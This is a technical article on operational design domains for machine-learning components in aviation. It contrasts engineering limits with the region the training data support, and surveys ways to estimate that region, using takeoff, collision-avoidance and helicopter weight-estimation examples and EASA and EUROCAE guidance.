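# Operational design domains for machine-learning models: engineering limits, training support, and the inputs that fall between them

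## The engineering envelope and the training-supported region

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system, or one of its components, is designed to work. For most machines, engineers write these conditions as limits, such as a speed range, a maximum temperature, or a ban on combining two settings. A machine-learning model, however, learns its behaviour from examples, and engineers may permit conditions for which it had hardly any. Its ODD therefore needs two boundaries, one based on engineering knowledge and one based on the training data.

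*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a learned component used during takeoff, at speeds from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 (airspeed divided by the local speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. An aircraft rolling at Mach 0.2 along a runway 1,000 feet below sea level is within both limits, and all its sensors read within range. But Kaakai and colleagues assume that there are too few records of takeoffs below sea level for machine learning, so they start the model's own domain at 0 feet, while the component around it keeps the lower limit of −1,300 feet.

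A cutoff at sea level is enough there because the gap is in altitude alone. Other gaps are in combinations of parameters. Suppose the takeoff records from high airfields all come from light aircraft, which lift off slowly, and the fast takeoffs all come from heavy jets at coastal airports. A reading of Mach 0.38 at 14,000 feet is within the specified limits, and the training set contains takeoffs at that speed and takeoffs at that altitude, but none near both values at once. A check that compares speed and altitude separately with their minimum and maximum values in the training set would accept this reading.

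### The ODD in cars and in aviation

The concept comes from driving automation. SAE International, an engineering society that publishes vehicle standards, first issued its taxonomy of driving automation, known as J3016, in January 2014. That edition used the term "driving mode" for a type of driving, such as merging onto an expressway or crawling through a traffic jam. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016) replaced many of those uses with "operational design domain", defined as the specific conditions under which a driving automation system, or a feature of one, "is designed to function". A system might work only on a particular military base, only below 25 mph or only in daylight. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions* (2021) keeps the core of that wording but, instead of driving modes, lists restrictions of environment,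 geography and time of day, along with traffic or road features that must be present or absent. The term has since reached international regulation. A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), and the guidance document for those rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, covers operational design domains.

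Both SAE definitions concern what the designers intended, and neither mentions training data. Many of the limits on a car have physical causes. In *Defining the operating environment*, University of York guidance for the automotive industry, Hawkins gives two examples: cameras may work poorly in bright sunlight at an oblique angle, and water or ice on the road changes the stopping distance. He also suggests using the ODD to judge the coverage of datasets, meaning how far the data fill the permitted conditions, which only makes sense if a permitted condition can lack data.

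Aviation engineers already used a similar concept, the flight envelope, which is the set of combinations of altitude and Mach number at which an aircraft type must operate properly. Kaakai and colleagues start from the operational domain of the whole aircraft, meaning all foreseeable conditions in which it has to fulfil its missions, and allocate it to the layers of the design. Each layer's portion is its ODD. The ML constituent is near the bottom and consists of the learned model and its input and output processing. The model also has its own ODD, which may match the constituent's or be smaller, as in the takeoff case. It may also extend beyond the whole system's domain if engineers want extra robustness. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, counts the ODD among the new concepts that data-driven AI requires.

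Torens and Gupta (2025), in a poster from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describe the ODD as a formal statement of allowed conditions, such as altitude range, lighting and weather. They list checking whether operating conditions match the training distribution as a separate task. An engineer making that check must first define what it means for the training data to cover an input.

### Density, support and level sets

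Let x be an input, a list of numbers such as altitude and Mach number. The standard assumption is that the N training records are independent draws from one probability distribution over inputs and their correct outputs, called the training distribution. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) states this assumption for learned components in robots. Coverage depends only on the inputs, whose density p(x) is the probability per unit of volume near x. A small region of volume V around x has a probability of about p(x)·V, so it should contain about N·p(x)·V training records.

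In a set of 10,000 recorded takeoffs, a window 200 feet high and Mach 0.04 wide (V = 8) should contain about eight records where the density is 10⁻⁴ in these units. Where the density is 10⁻⁷, the expected number is 0.008, and about 99 in 100 training sets of this size would have no records in the window.

In mathematics, the support of a distribution is the set of points around which every ball, however small, has a probability above zero. This set is nearly useless as a boundary for a model. A Gaussian, or normal, density is proportional to exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance from the mean in standard deviations, and it never reaches zero. Ten standard deviations out, the density is about 2 × 10⁻²² of its peak, yet the point belongs to the support, as does every other point in the space. If an engineer fitted a Gaussian to airfield elevations, its support would include a runway at 100,000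 feet. Treating the recorded data as the whole distribution fails too, because the support then shrinks to the recorded points themselves. It excludes any new input that doesn't match one of them exactly, even if the difference is only in the last decimal place.

In practice, engineers choose a threshold τ > 0 and keep the set {x : p(x) ≥ τ}, rather than every point where the density is above zero. This set is called a density level set, or by some authors a "superlevel set". For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, τ = 0.054 gives the interval from −2 to 2, which holds about 95 per cent of the probability. Raising τ shrinks the interval, and lowering it towards zero makes the interval grow without bound. No region of smaller volume holds as much probability as a density level set.

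Nobody knows p exactly, so engineers use an estimate of it or some other support score, a number for how well the training data cover the neighbourhood of an input. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) places a bump-shaped function, or kernel, on each recorded point and combines the kernels into an "affinity" between 0 and 1. Like the Gaussian, most kernels are nowhere zero, so the paper counts an input as inside the domain only if its affinity reaches a threshold.

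The choice of threshold τ should take into account the size of the dataset and the scale of measurement. A thousand records and a million records from the same distribution have the same density p(x), but the larger dataset has about a thousand times as many examples near x, so a τ that suits it may be far too lenient for the smaller one. Density also changes with the scale of measurement. Converting feet to metres multiplies every density by the same factor, and the engineer can rescale τ to match. Replacing a pressure with its logarithm stretches some parts of the axis more than others, which changes the level set itself.

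Defining the training-supported region as a level set leaves some room for judgement, but less than the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) does. Engineers call an input OOD when it is unlike those from the training distribution, but Sinha and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed, precise definition of the term. With a level set, the choices are explicit, so anyone who knows the score, the scale and τ can work out whether a given input is inside the region.

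### The four cases

The engineering envelope, E, is the set of inputs that satisfy every range and every rule on combinations that engineers have set on grounds of physics, design and safety. The training-supported region, S, is the set of inputs whose support score reaches the threshold. Every input falls into one of four cases: in both sets, in E only, in S only, or in neither. Kaakai and colleagues note that heavier aircraft, such as cargo aircraft, often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. The takeoff example can illustrate all four cases if we assume that the training records contain many such takeoffs from airfields above sea level.

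| Where the input lies | Takeoff example | What the case means |
|---|---|---|
| In both E and S | Mach 0.2 at 2,000 ft | The limits permit the condition and the training data cover it, so the system may use the model's output. |
| In E only | Mach 0.2 at −1,000 ft | The limits permit the condition but the data are too thin to rely on the model; this is an unsupported input, and a fallback has to take over from the model. |
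| In S only | Mach 0.45 at 2,000 ft | The data cover the condition but the limits forbid it, so the model stays out of use there however well it might predict. |
| In neither | Mach 0.45 at −1,000 ft | The limits forbid the condition and the data are thin as well, so either check is enough to reject it. |

Data can accumulate beyond a limit because engineers collected them on purpose, to make the model robust near the boundary, or because operators broke the limit, among other reasons. Recording a condition does not make it permitted. The method of Christensen and colleagues finds where operational data are dense, and they state as a limitation that it keeps recorded unsafe conditions inside the region and leaves out valid conditions that nobody recorded. Records beyond a limit can still be a good reason to review the limit. If the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft, the upper bound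 stays at Mach 0.4. If they forgot about cargo aircraft, a requirement is missing and the bound should rise, to Mach 0.5 in the example of Kaakai and colleagues. Someone who knows what the component is for has to decide which is the case, regardless of how many takeoffs the dataset contains.

The opposite mistake, assuming the model can handle every permitted condition, is easier to make because a list of limits doesn't show which conditions the model can handle. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that performance will drop when a system enters a part of its ODD that the training data covered poorly. One illustration uses photographs of stop signs. A system trained on signs in moderately difficult conditions would have trouble with the same signs in harsher weather, when a car must still obey them.

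Much of an engineering envelope can lack training support. Christensen and colleagues found this in aircraft collision avoidance, where they could compare a region built from data with a domain whose parameter ranges they already knew. They used 622,110 recorded states for the component that gives vertical advice and 385,925 for the horizontal one. They set the threshold so that at most 10 per cent of inputs like the recorded ones would fall below it, and tested each region with a million points. Of the points inside the known domain, the vertical region accepted 59 per cent and the horizontal region 46 per cent. The researchers attribute the shortfall to the recorded states not covering large parts of the known domain.

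These percentages depend on how the test points were chosen. Half were drawn uniformly from the parameter ranges, with the ranges of continuous parameters widened by 10 per cent, and half lay close to recorded states. The percentages do not measure shares of flying time, and an aircraft in service may seldom enter the unsupported parts of the domain. Even so, several hundred thousand records left much of the domain unsupported, although it had only a handful of parameters. In the same test, more than 99 per cent of the accepted points lay inside the known domain. This is weaker evidence that the "S only" case is rare, because the dataset itself was drawn from the ranges required for safe operation.

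### What each region can and cannot tell

E encodes knowledge of hazards, including hazards that appear in no dataset. An engineer can forbid a steep turn at low speed because the wing would stall, without needing data from an actual stall. But an input's membership in E does not show that anyone collected data near it, or that the model learned anything from such data.

If x lies in S, the model had training examples close to x. Those examples may have been unsafe or wrongly labelled. The density p(x) depends only on the inputs, so a record with a wrong label adds as much to it as a record with a correct one. Even with perfect labels, inferring a good answer at x from many nearby examples requires a further assumption. The National Academies describe it as an assumption of smoothness, meaning that the right response for an input between training points should lie between the responses at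 those points. Where the true relation has a sudden jump, dense data on either side may not help much.

A prediction can be wrong even when its input lies in both E and S. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone with slowly wearing actuators. As they wear, the drone responds differently to commands, so the learned model of its motion can become dangerously inaccurate. The commands and positions that go into the model may still look normal and lie well inside E and S. Sinha and colleagues also warn that a model can predict badly on rare inputs even when the operating and training distributions are identical, because a finite dataset contains few of them. These inputs stay in S unless τ is strict enough to exclude them.

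Both checks can miss a failure when the ODD omits a parameter that matters. Kaakai and colleagues use the word "novelty" for data that lie within an ODD as written but would lie outside it if the description had one more parameter. In the takeoff example, where the two parameters are speed and altitude, a takeoff through slush can have the same values as thousands of dry ones and pass both checks, even if slush affects what the model has to predict. Faulty data can also pass. An altitude of 3,000 metres that a program reads as 3,000 feet is an ordinary value, probably close to many training records. Kaakai and colleagues call such points "inliers" and note that they are hard to tell from good data, so they are best caught in the handling of units and sensor readings, before the input reaches either check.

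## Setting the engineering envelope

Engineers set the envelope from the top down, starting with the job the whole system has to do and finishing with limits on the model's numerical inputs. If they started with the model, they could choose limits that suit it and overlook a condition the aircraft is sure to meet. In Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning (March 2024), EASA asks developers to begin with a concept of operations. This describes who will use the system, for which tasks and in which scenarios, including those in which it performs worse than it should. The operational domain is part of that description.

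### From parameters to recorded limits

The first step is to list the parameters, which Kaakai and colleagues group into three types. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as air temperature, wind or dust, and for a component that uses a camera they include brightness and contrast. Operational parameters describe the aircraft's own state, such as its altitude, Mach number and pitch angle. System-health parameters cover whether the component must work only when all other equipment is sound, or also with a failed sensor or a damaged control surface. Designers can easily leave out system health because they tend to picture a working machine. If the designers of the delivery drone that Sinha and colleagues describe had listed actuator wear, they would have had to decide how much wear the model could tolerate.

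Next, each parameter needs a range, a unit and a reference point. An altitude of zero, for example, can mean sea level or the ground under the aircraft. Where relevant, Kaakai and colleagues also record how often each value occurs over a given period.

Once the parameters have ranges, the next step is to set rules on their combinations. EASA describes the general case, in which the range of one parameter depends on the value of another. For example, an aircraft's lowest safe speed rises with its weight, so a single minimum would be too low for a heavy aircraft or needlessly high for a light one.

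The engineers then allocate the domain from the system to the ML constituent, and from there to the model. A lower layer may have narrower or wider ranges, and it may also get new parameters. For example, vibration can blur a camera's image, so a lower layer may include blur as a parameter even though the system's list of flight conditions does not.

When a lower layer gets a narrower range, the layers above must handle the difference. In the takeoff example, something other than the model must handle the 1,300 feet below sea level. EASA defines "derived requirements" as requirements that come out of the learning process and may have no higher-level requirement behind them. It asks developers to pass all of them to the people responsible for the system and its safety assessment, who might otherwise keep assuming that the model works below sea level.

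Finally, the engineers record where each limit came from. EASA asks them to trace the constituent's parameters to the corresponding parameters of the operational domain, where these exist. It also helps to write down the reason for each limit, as in this record for the takeoff example.

| Limit | Applies to | Reason | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.4 or below | Constituent and model | The requirement, if the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft | A decision to include cargo aircraft |
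| −1,300 ft or above | Constituent | The range of takeoff altitudes allocated to the constituent | A change in the aircraft's operational domain |
| 0 ft or above | Model | Too few records of takeoffs below sea level | New records from low airfields, and a fresh test of the model |
| Not Mach 0 at 15,000 ft | Constituent and model | No runway exists at that altitude | A higher airport |

In software, most of these limits are comparisons with a constant, so a programmer reading the code could not tell that new training data would justify moving only one of them. If an engineer groups the limit at 0 feet with the physical limits, every takeoff below sea level changes from an unsupported input to a forbidden one, and the engineer may never look for the missing records.

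### Boxes, polytopes and logical rules

Setting a separate range for each parameter defines a box. For parameters x₁ to x_d, the box is the set of inputs with lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i, which takes 2d limits. A box is easy to read and to check, because software can compare each parameter with its own limits. But it contains every combination of permitted values, so it cannot express a speed limit that depends on altitude.

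A polytope can exclude a corner of a box because it also has limits on weighted sums, of the form a₁x₁ + … + a_dx_d ≤ b. Kaakai and colleagues treat an aircraft at rest at 15,000 feet as infeasible, since no runway is that high. Suppose engineers remove this corner of the takeoff box with the rule h − 5,000·M ≤ 14,500, where h is the altitude in feet and M is the Mach number. The ceiling is then 14,500 feet for an aircraft at rest and rises to 15,000 feet at Mach 0.1. This cut turns the rectangle into a pentagon, and Kaakai and colleagues also draw the takeoff domain as an irregular pentagon.

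Polytopes are always convex, meaning that if two points belong to the envelope, so does every point on the straight line between them. Some machines have safe operating regions that aren't convex. A ship's engine might run safely at 50 and 70 revolutions per minute but make the propeller shaft vibrate dangerously at 60. Any polytope that contains the two safe speeds also contains the dangerous one.

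Logical rules, built from "and", "or" and "if", can express this limit as "below 55 or above 65". They also work for conditions that are not quantities, such as a failed sensor or ice on a runway. They can express any box or polytope too, since each is a list of inequalities joined by "and".

Mistakes are harder to see in an envelope defined by rules than in a box, which sets a separate range for each parameter. In a list of 50 rules, two may contradict each other and leave no permitted speed for icy runways, and a reader could easily miss the conflict. Rules also make testing harder. An engineer can draw test points from a box by picking a value for each parameter separately. With rules, the simplest method is to draw from the surrounding box and discard the points that break a rule. If the envelope fills 1 per cent of the box, each usable test point takes about 100 draws. A sensible default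 is therefore a box, plus a rule wherever engineers know of a hazard or an impossible combination.

### Data categories in the takeoff example

Once engineers have set the limits, they can sort inputs by where they fall relative to those limits. Kaakai and colleagues define categories for this and illustrate them with points in the takeoff domain.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
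| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its minimum or maximum | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft, for the model |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their extremes, in a combination the component is meant to handle | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft, for the model |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their extremes, in a combination outside the intended function | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft |
| Outlier | Data outside the domain | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft, for the model |
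| Inlier | Faulty data that land inside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 2,000 ft, when the true altitude was 20,000 ft |
| Novelty | Data inside the domain as written, but outside it if the description had one more parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, in unusually warm air |

The formal definition of a corner case requires only one parameter at an extreme, so every edge case would also be a corner case. All of Kaakai and colleagues' examples have two parameters at an extreme, and the table follows the examples.

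The same point can fall into different categories for the model and the constituent. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the constituent, whose limits it just meets. Mach 0.1 at 0 feet is an edge case for the model and nominal for the constituent. A test engineer has to label each test case separately for the model and the constituent, because the constituent must respond properly to inputs that the model should never receive.

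Kaakai and colleagues derive requirements from the categories. The model must generalise from its training data to new nominal data and behave correctly on edge cases and feasible corner cases. Developers must keep outliers, inliers and novelties out of the training set. The categories also help them decide how the system should respond to each kind of input, for instance by switching to another function.

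A box with two parameters has four corners, so testing all of them is practical. The number of corners doubles with each added parameter, so a box with 14 parameters has 2¹⁴, or 16,384. Many of these corners will be infeasible, but someone has to decide which ones are.

The categories cannot replace an estimate of data density. For example, the earlier reading of Mach 0.38 at 14,000 feet is not near any limit, but no training record has a similar combination of speed and altitude.

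### Parameters missing from the list

Novelty is the most troublesome category because its cause is outside the description that engineers use to look for it. In an example from Kaakai and colleagues, a takeoff at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet gets a response suited to Mach 0.225 at the same altitude. They attribute this to air temperature, which is not one of the domain's two parameters. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number, and the model receives a value that looks ordinary but is wrong for the conditions.

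The size of the shift is only illustrative. The speed of sound grows with the square root of absolute temperature. At the standard temperature for 14,000 feet, about −13 °C, warming the air by 30 degrees would lower the reading from Mach 0.3 to about 0.284. A reading of 0.225 at the same airspeed would require air at nearly 190 °C.

A realistic change in temperature can still matter. Suppose a learned component uses only Mach number and altitude to estimate how far an aircraft will roll if the pilot aborts the takeoff. At a given Mach number, the square of the airspeed is proportional to absolute temperature. In still air, an aircraft at Mach 0.2 therefore has about 17 per cent more kinetic energy at 35 °C than at −10 °C, and needs that much more distance to stop with the same braking force. If all the training records come from cold days, the component will underestimate the stopping distance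 on hot days.

As with the slush in the earlier example, no check that uses only the listed parameters can detect this. Let x stand for the listed parameters and z for the missing one. The density of x in the training data, p(x) = ∫ p(x, z) dz, combines records from all values of z, so it can be high even if p(x, z) is almost zero at that day's temperature. The cold takeoff and the hot one have the same x, so range checks, rules on combinations and density estimates must give the same result for both.

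Kaakai and colleagues argue that monitoring in operation may be unable to detect novelty, because engineers would already have put any relevant features they could detect at runtime on the parameter list. But designers can leave out a relevant quantity that aircraft routinely measure, such as air temperature. Engineers can record such quantities even when the model doesn't use them, and check whether its errors vary with them. If the errors do vary, the list probably needs another parameter.

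Kaakai and colleagues expect engineers to discover missing parameters while testing, validating the domain, or analysing data from service. A monitor can also catch some of the effects of a missing parameter if the model's output leaves its permitted range. Before then, EASA wants subject matter experts to review whether the ODD's parameters, ranges and dependencies are correct and complete. A pilot or a performance engineer would probably ask about temperature straight away.

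Adding the parameter spreads the existing records over one more dimension, where the hot takeoffs have no records near them. A density check can then detect these takeoffs as unsupported inputs, but adding the parameter does not make the model correct on hot days.

### A helicopter weight estimator

Helicopters have no on-board sensor for their own weight, so it is usually estimated by adding up the empty weight, crew, fuel and payload, with a pessimistic margin. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that estimates the weight during takeoff. The work comes from Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, a French aerospace research organisation, and uses data from Airbus helicopters in service.

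The model's input is a 12-second recording of 14 flight parameters, including speed, altitude and engine power, sampled twice per second. This gives 25 time steps and 350 numbers. The domain sets a lower and an upper bound for each parameter, and these apply at every time step. Valot and colleagues give 0 to 90 metres per second as an example of a range for speed. The bounds alone would allow a recording in which the speed jumps from 0 to 90 metres per second between two consecutive time steps, an acceleration of about 18 g. A limit on rates of change would exclude it.

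The bounds may be narrower than the ranges the system can supply, either because the datasets cover some areas too thinly or because the model behaves poorly there. An engineer should record which reason applies, because more data may fix thin coverage but won't fix poor behavior if the 14 parameters contain too little information about weight in that area.

Along with the weight, the constituent outputs a validity flag, which is true when the inputs lie in the domain and false otherwise. A set of rules determines the flag's value. For example, one rule makes it false when the first parameter is below some value α and the tenth is above some value β. This rule cuts a rectangular notch out of one corner of the box, leaving a shape that no convex polytope can reproduce. But engineers have to find each notch themselves. With fourteen parameters, they have 91 pairs to consider, as well as combinations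 of three or more and changes over time.

For inputs that the rules miss, the system's design includes a separate OOD detector, a model outside the ML constituent that learns from unlabelled data. Valot and colleagues leave developing it jointly with the weight estimator to future work, so their tests give no evidence of how well it would recognise unsupported inputs.

The weight estimates were required to have a mean absolute error below 3 per cent of the maximum takeoff weight, and the model achieved 1.9 per cent on 2,110 test records. The researchers resampled the errors 10,000 times to see how much this figure depended on the particular records, and found an upper bound of 2 per cent at 99 per cent confidence. They take the bound to hold for the whole domain, but that follows only if the test records represent it, because resampling can't add conditions missing from the records.

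An average can also hide large errors in a region with few test records. If 1 per cent of the test records came from a region where the mean error was 10 per cent of maximum takeoff weight, they would raise the overall mean error by less than 0.1 percentage points, and the model would still easily meet its requirement.

A box does have an advantage for verification. Valot and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which takes a range for every input and computes the range of values that each layer of a network can produce. They showed that, for any input within the specified ranges, the intermediate results fit the number formats on the aircraft's computer. The proof covers even impossible recordings such as the 18 g jump. It rules out numerical overflow but doesn't show whether the estimated weight is accurate.

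### Aviation guidance and its status

Under EASA's Issue 02, the requirements for the constituent must include monitoring of its ODD and, separately, detection of OOD inputs, as well as performance monitoring and data recording. A validity flag based on ranges and rules would cover only the ODD monitoring. The objective doesn't prescribe a score or threshold for ODD monitoring or OOD detection.

Issue 02 also tells developers to consider nominal data, edge and corner cases, outliers, inliers and novelties when defining the ODD. It is less helpful on how to derive the constituent's domain from the system's. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, identifies this derivation and the tracing between the two domains as a remaining challenge for developers who use EASA's framework.

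Proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to what EASA (2026) calls "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. With no pilot there to notice a strange output, more depends on automatic checks of the domain. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the opening chapters, EASA describes the operational domain and the ODD as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can trace conventional software's behaviour to written requirements, while for a learned model they can at least show that it produced an output under conditions they had declared suitable for it.

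Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 is EASA's first step towards turning such guidance into regulation. EASA presents it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, in response to the EU's AI Act. A flight-training manager cited in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists the operational domain among its main topics. In a conference paper on its overall approach, EASA (2026) suggests questions that aviation authorities could ask developers, including where the boundaries of the intended domain lie, what the system should not be used for, and how the developer will detect data drift after deployment.

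EUROCAE, a European body for aviation standards, and SAE International are writing the industry standard together, EUROCAE as ED-324 and SAE as ARP6983. Kaakai and colleagues wrote their account of ODDs as one of its foundations. In Valot and colleagues' application of the draft, the requirements for an ML constituent consist of its ODD and requirements on performance, stability and robustness. The draft that SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) presented in August 2025 covers only supervised models that no longer learn in service. For airborne systems, it goes no higher than Design Assurance Level C, the middle of five levels, so it excludes functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Valot and colleagues assume level C for their weight estimator.

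None of these documents yet sets binding requirements for an ODD. The table shows their status as given in the organisations' own pages and papers, the latest from September and October 2026.

| Document | History | Latest status found |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 | Published guidance, which EASA does not regard as definitive but may refer to in certification projects |
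| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August | Still "proposed" in EASA's paper for a conference in September 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Published on 10 November 2025 | Still a proposal in the same paper from EASA |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Open for comment from August to mid-September 2025 | A draft in October 2026, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026 |

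EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the working group responsible for ED-324, contains the entry for that document and also lists supporting information and use cases for June 2027. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) gives the consultation dates. EASA planned to follow the NPA with a second proposal in 2026 that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

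The NPA covers unsupervised learning but the draft standard, ED-324, does not, which matters for anyone who wants to check training support with a learned detector. In the helicopter system, the weight estimator falls within the standard's scope, but the detector that should recognise unfamiliar inputs falls outside it. A developer who follows the standard would have to justify that detector in some other way.

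## Estimating the training-supported region from data

When a model's inputs are a modest number of measured parameters, engineers can check training support without a learned detector like the one planned for the helicopter. Several standard methods compute a support score or a supported region from the training inputs, without using the labels. Images and text have too many dimensions for these methods, unless another model first condenses each input into a short list of learned features.

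Chemists have compared such methods for years. Their QSAR (quantitative structure-activity relationship) models predict a compound's properties from numbers that describe its structure. A model's applicability domain is the region in which chemists consider its predictions reliable, and OECD principles adopted in 2004 require one for any QSAR proposed for regulatory use. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) sorts the main methods into four groups, based on ranges, geometric shapes, distances and probability densities.

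### Preparing the records

Most of the methods measure distances, which depend on units. In feet and Mach numbers, takeoffs at the same speed from airfields at 2,000 and 2,050 feet are 50 units apart, while takeoffs at Mach 0.1 and Mach 0.4 from the same airfield are only 0.3 units apart, so without scaling, speed would barely affect the distance. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, rescale every parameter of their materials data to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Christensen and colleagues map each parameter to the interval from −1 to 1. For their aviation data, they set the ends of the interval from the known domain. This is safer than using the smallest and largest recorded values, because a single faulty altitude of 100,000 feet would then compress the real altitudes into a small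 part of the interval.

Duplicate records can also distort a density estimate. An aircraft that waits on the runway for ten minutes, with a recorder storing four readings per second, adds 2,400 almost identical records to the dataset. These give the model about as much variety as one record but create a tall peak in the density estimate. To merge duplicates, Christensen and colleagues divide each parameter into cells as wide as the recorder's resolution and keep one record per occupied cell. They measured the effect by intersection over union (IoU), the volume two regions share divided by the volume they cover together, which is 1 for identical regions. Duplicates reduced the IoU with the duplicate-free region to 0.685, and merging them raised it to 0.936. Cells that are too wide, however, merge states that really differ.

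Some parameters need individual treatment. One input to the collision-avoidance system is its previous advisory, which Christensen and colleagues code as a whole number and treat as an ordinary coordinate. They justify this for the vertical component on the grounds that neighbouring codes stand for similar commands. Codes for runway surfaces have no such order, so it is better to estimate a separate region for each surface. Angles also need care, because headings of 179° and −179° are only 2 degrees apart but differ numerically by 358. The DLR method does not account for this, but replacing each angle with its sine and cosine solves the problem.

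A parameter that never varies in the data has no scale. The intruding aircraft's vertical speed was zero in every record of the vertical dataset, so the researchers left it out of the calculation. Engineers who leave out a constant parameter should add a rule that rejects any other value of it. Otherwise, the check will accept a climbing intruder, which the training data never contained.

Correlated parameters fill a narrow diagonal band, which axis-aligned methods describe poorly. Principal component analysis (PCA) can rotate the axes to follow the directions in which the data vary most. On a steep diagonal band with 100 records, Christensen and colleagues raised the IoU with the true region from 0.165 to 0.244 by letting their kernels tilt. Using 1,000 records instead helped more, raising the IoU to 0.744 with axis-aligned kernels.

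### Boxes, hulls and ellipsoids

The per-parameter range check accepts x if, for every parameter j, min xᵢⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ max xᵢⱼ, where i runs over the training records. It has no settings, although engineers often trim extreme values first. As in the takeoff example, it accepts combinations that never occurred. Data from a working plant seldom cover all the combinations within these ranges. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, consider the check practical when the training data come from simulations on a sufficiently dense grid, because the engineers then chose the combinations themselves.

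The convex hull is the smallest convex set that contains all the records. It consists of every weighted average Σλᵢxᵢ with weights λᵢ ≥ 0 that add up to 1, and a linear program can test whether such weights exist for a new input. In the dataset with slow takeoffs from high airfields and fast ones at the coast, the hull excludes Mach 0.38 at 14,000 feet but includes Mach 0.2 at 7,000 feet, even if no airfield in the data is near that elevation. The hull also includes any holes, gaps between clusters and inward curves in the data, and a single stray record can extend it a long way.

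Schweidtmann and colleagues therefore look for holes and clusters in the data before using a convex hull. They use persistent homology, which places a ball around every record, enlarges all the balls together and links records whose balls meet. In their example, ten separate points merge into five groups and then into a ring, whose hole eventually closes. A hole that lasts over a wide range of ball sizes is probably a real feature of the data, while one that closes quickly may come from chance spacing. They use the hull if they find neither holes nor separate clusters, and a one-class support vector machine otherwise.

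The Mahalanobis distance D measures how far an input is from the mean of the records, μ, allowing for the spread and correlation of the parameters:

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the records. A limit on D gives an ellipsoid. Chemists often use a related quantity, the leverage h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, where the rows of X are the training inputs. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS*, which concerns a family of fluorinated chemicals, combines a range check with a leverage limit of 3(p + 1)/n for p parameters and n records. If X includes a column of ones for the model's constant term, h = 1/n + D²/(n − 1). With two parameters and many records, the limit then works out at D² ≈ 8, which would exclude about 1.8 per cent of inputs from a Gaussian distribution.

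Distance from the mean can be misleading when the data don't form a single cluster. Suppose the ship's engine from the earlier example has equal numbers of records at 50 and 70 revolutions per minute, because operators avoid the dangerous speed of 60. The mean is 60, so the dangerous speed has a distance of zero, the best possible score.

### Neighbour distances and kernel densities

A k-nearest-neighbour score compares an input with individual records instead of their centre. One version is the average distance

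d(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖x − x₍ⱼ₎‖, for j = 1 to k,

where x₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th nearest training record. The engineer chooses k, the distance measure and the largest acceptable value, and k = 5 is a common choice. With k = 1, one stray or faulty record is enough to support everything around it. With k = 25, a genuine cluster of ten records has too few members to support inputs in its own midst. A single limit can also be too strict where records are sparse and too lenient where they are dense. Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues (2013), in *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain*, therefore give each training record its own limit.

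Kernel density estimation (KDE) places a bump on every record and averages the bumps:

p̂(x) = (1/(N·hᵈ)) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h),

where N is the number of records, d the number of parameters, K the kernel and h its width, or bandwidth. Schultz and colleagues use the Epanechnikov kernel, which is proportional to 1 − ‖u‖² for ‖u‖ below 1 and zero beyond. They turn the density into a dissimilarity score by dividing it by the highest density at any training record and subtracting the result from 1. An input farther than h from every record therefore scores exactly 1. With a Gaussian kernel, the region depends entirely on the threshold, which Sahigara and colleagues take from a chosen percentile of the densities at the training records.

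The width h decides whether a hole in the data shows up at all. For the engine with records at 50 and 70 revolutions per minute, a Gaussian kernel gives these densities, relative to the density at 50:

| Kernel width (rpm) | Density at 51 rpm | Density at 60 rpm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.000004 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 1.02 | 1.07 |

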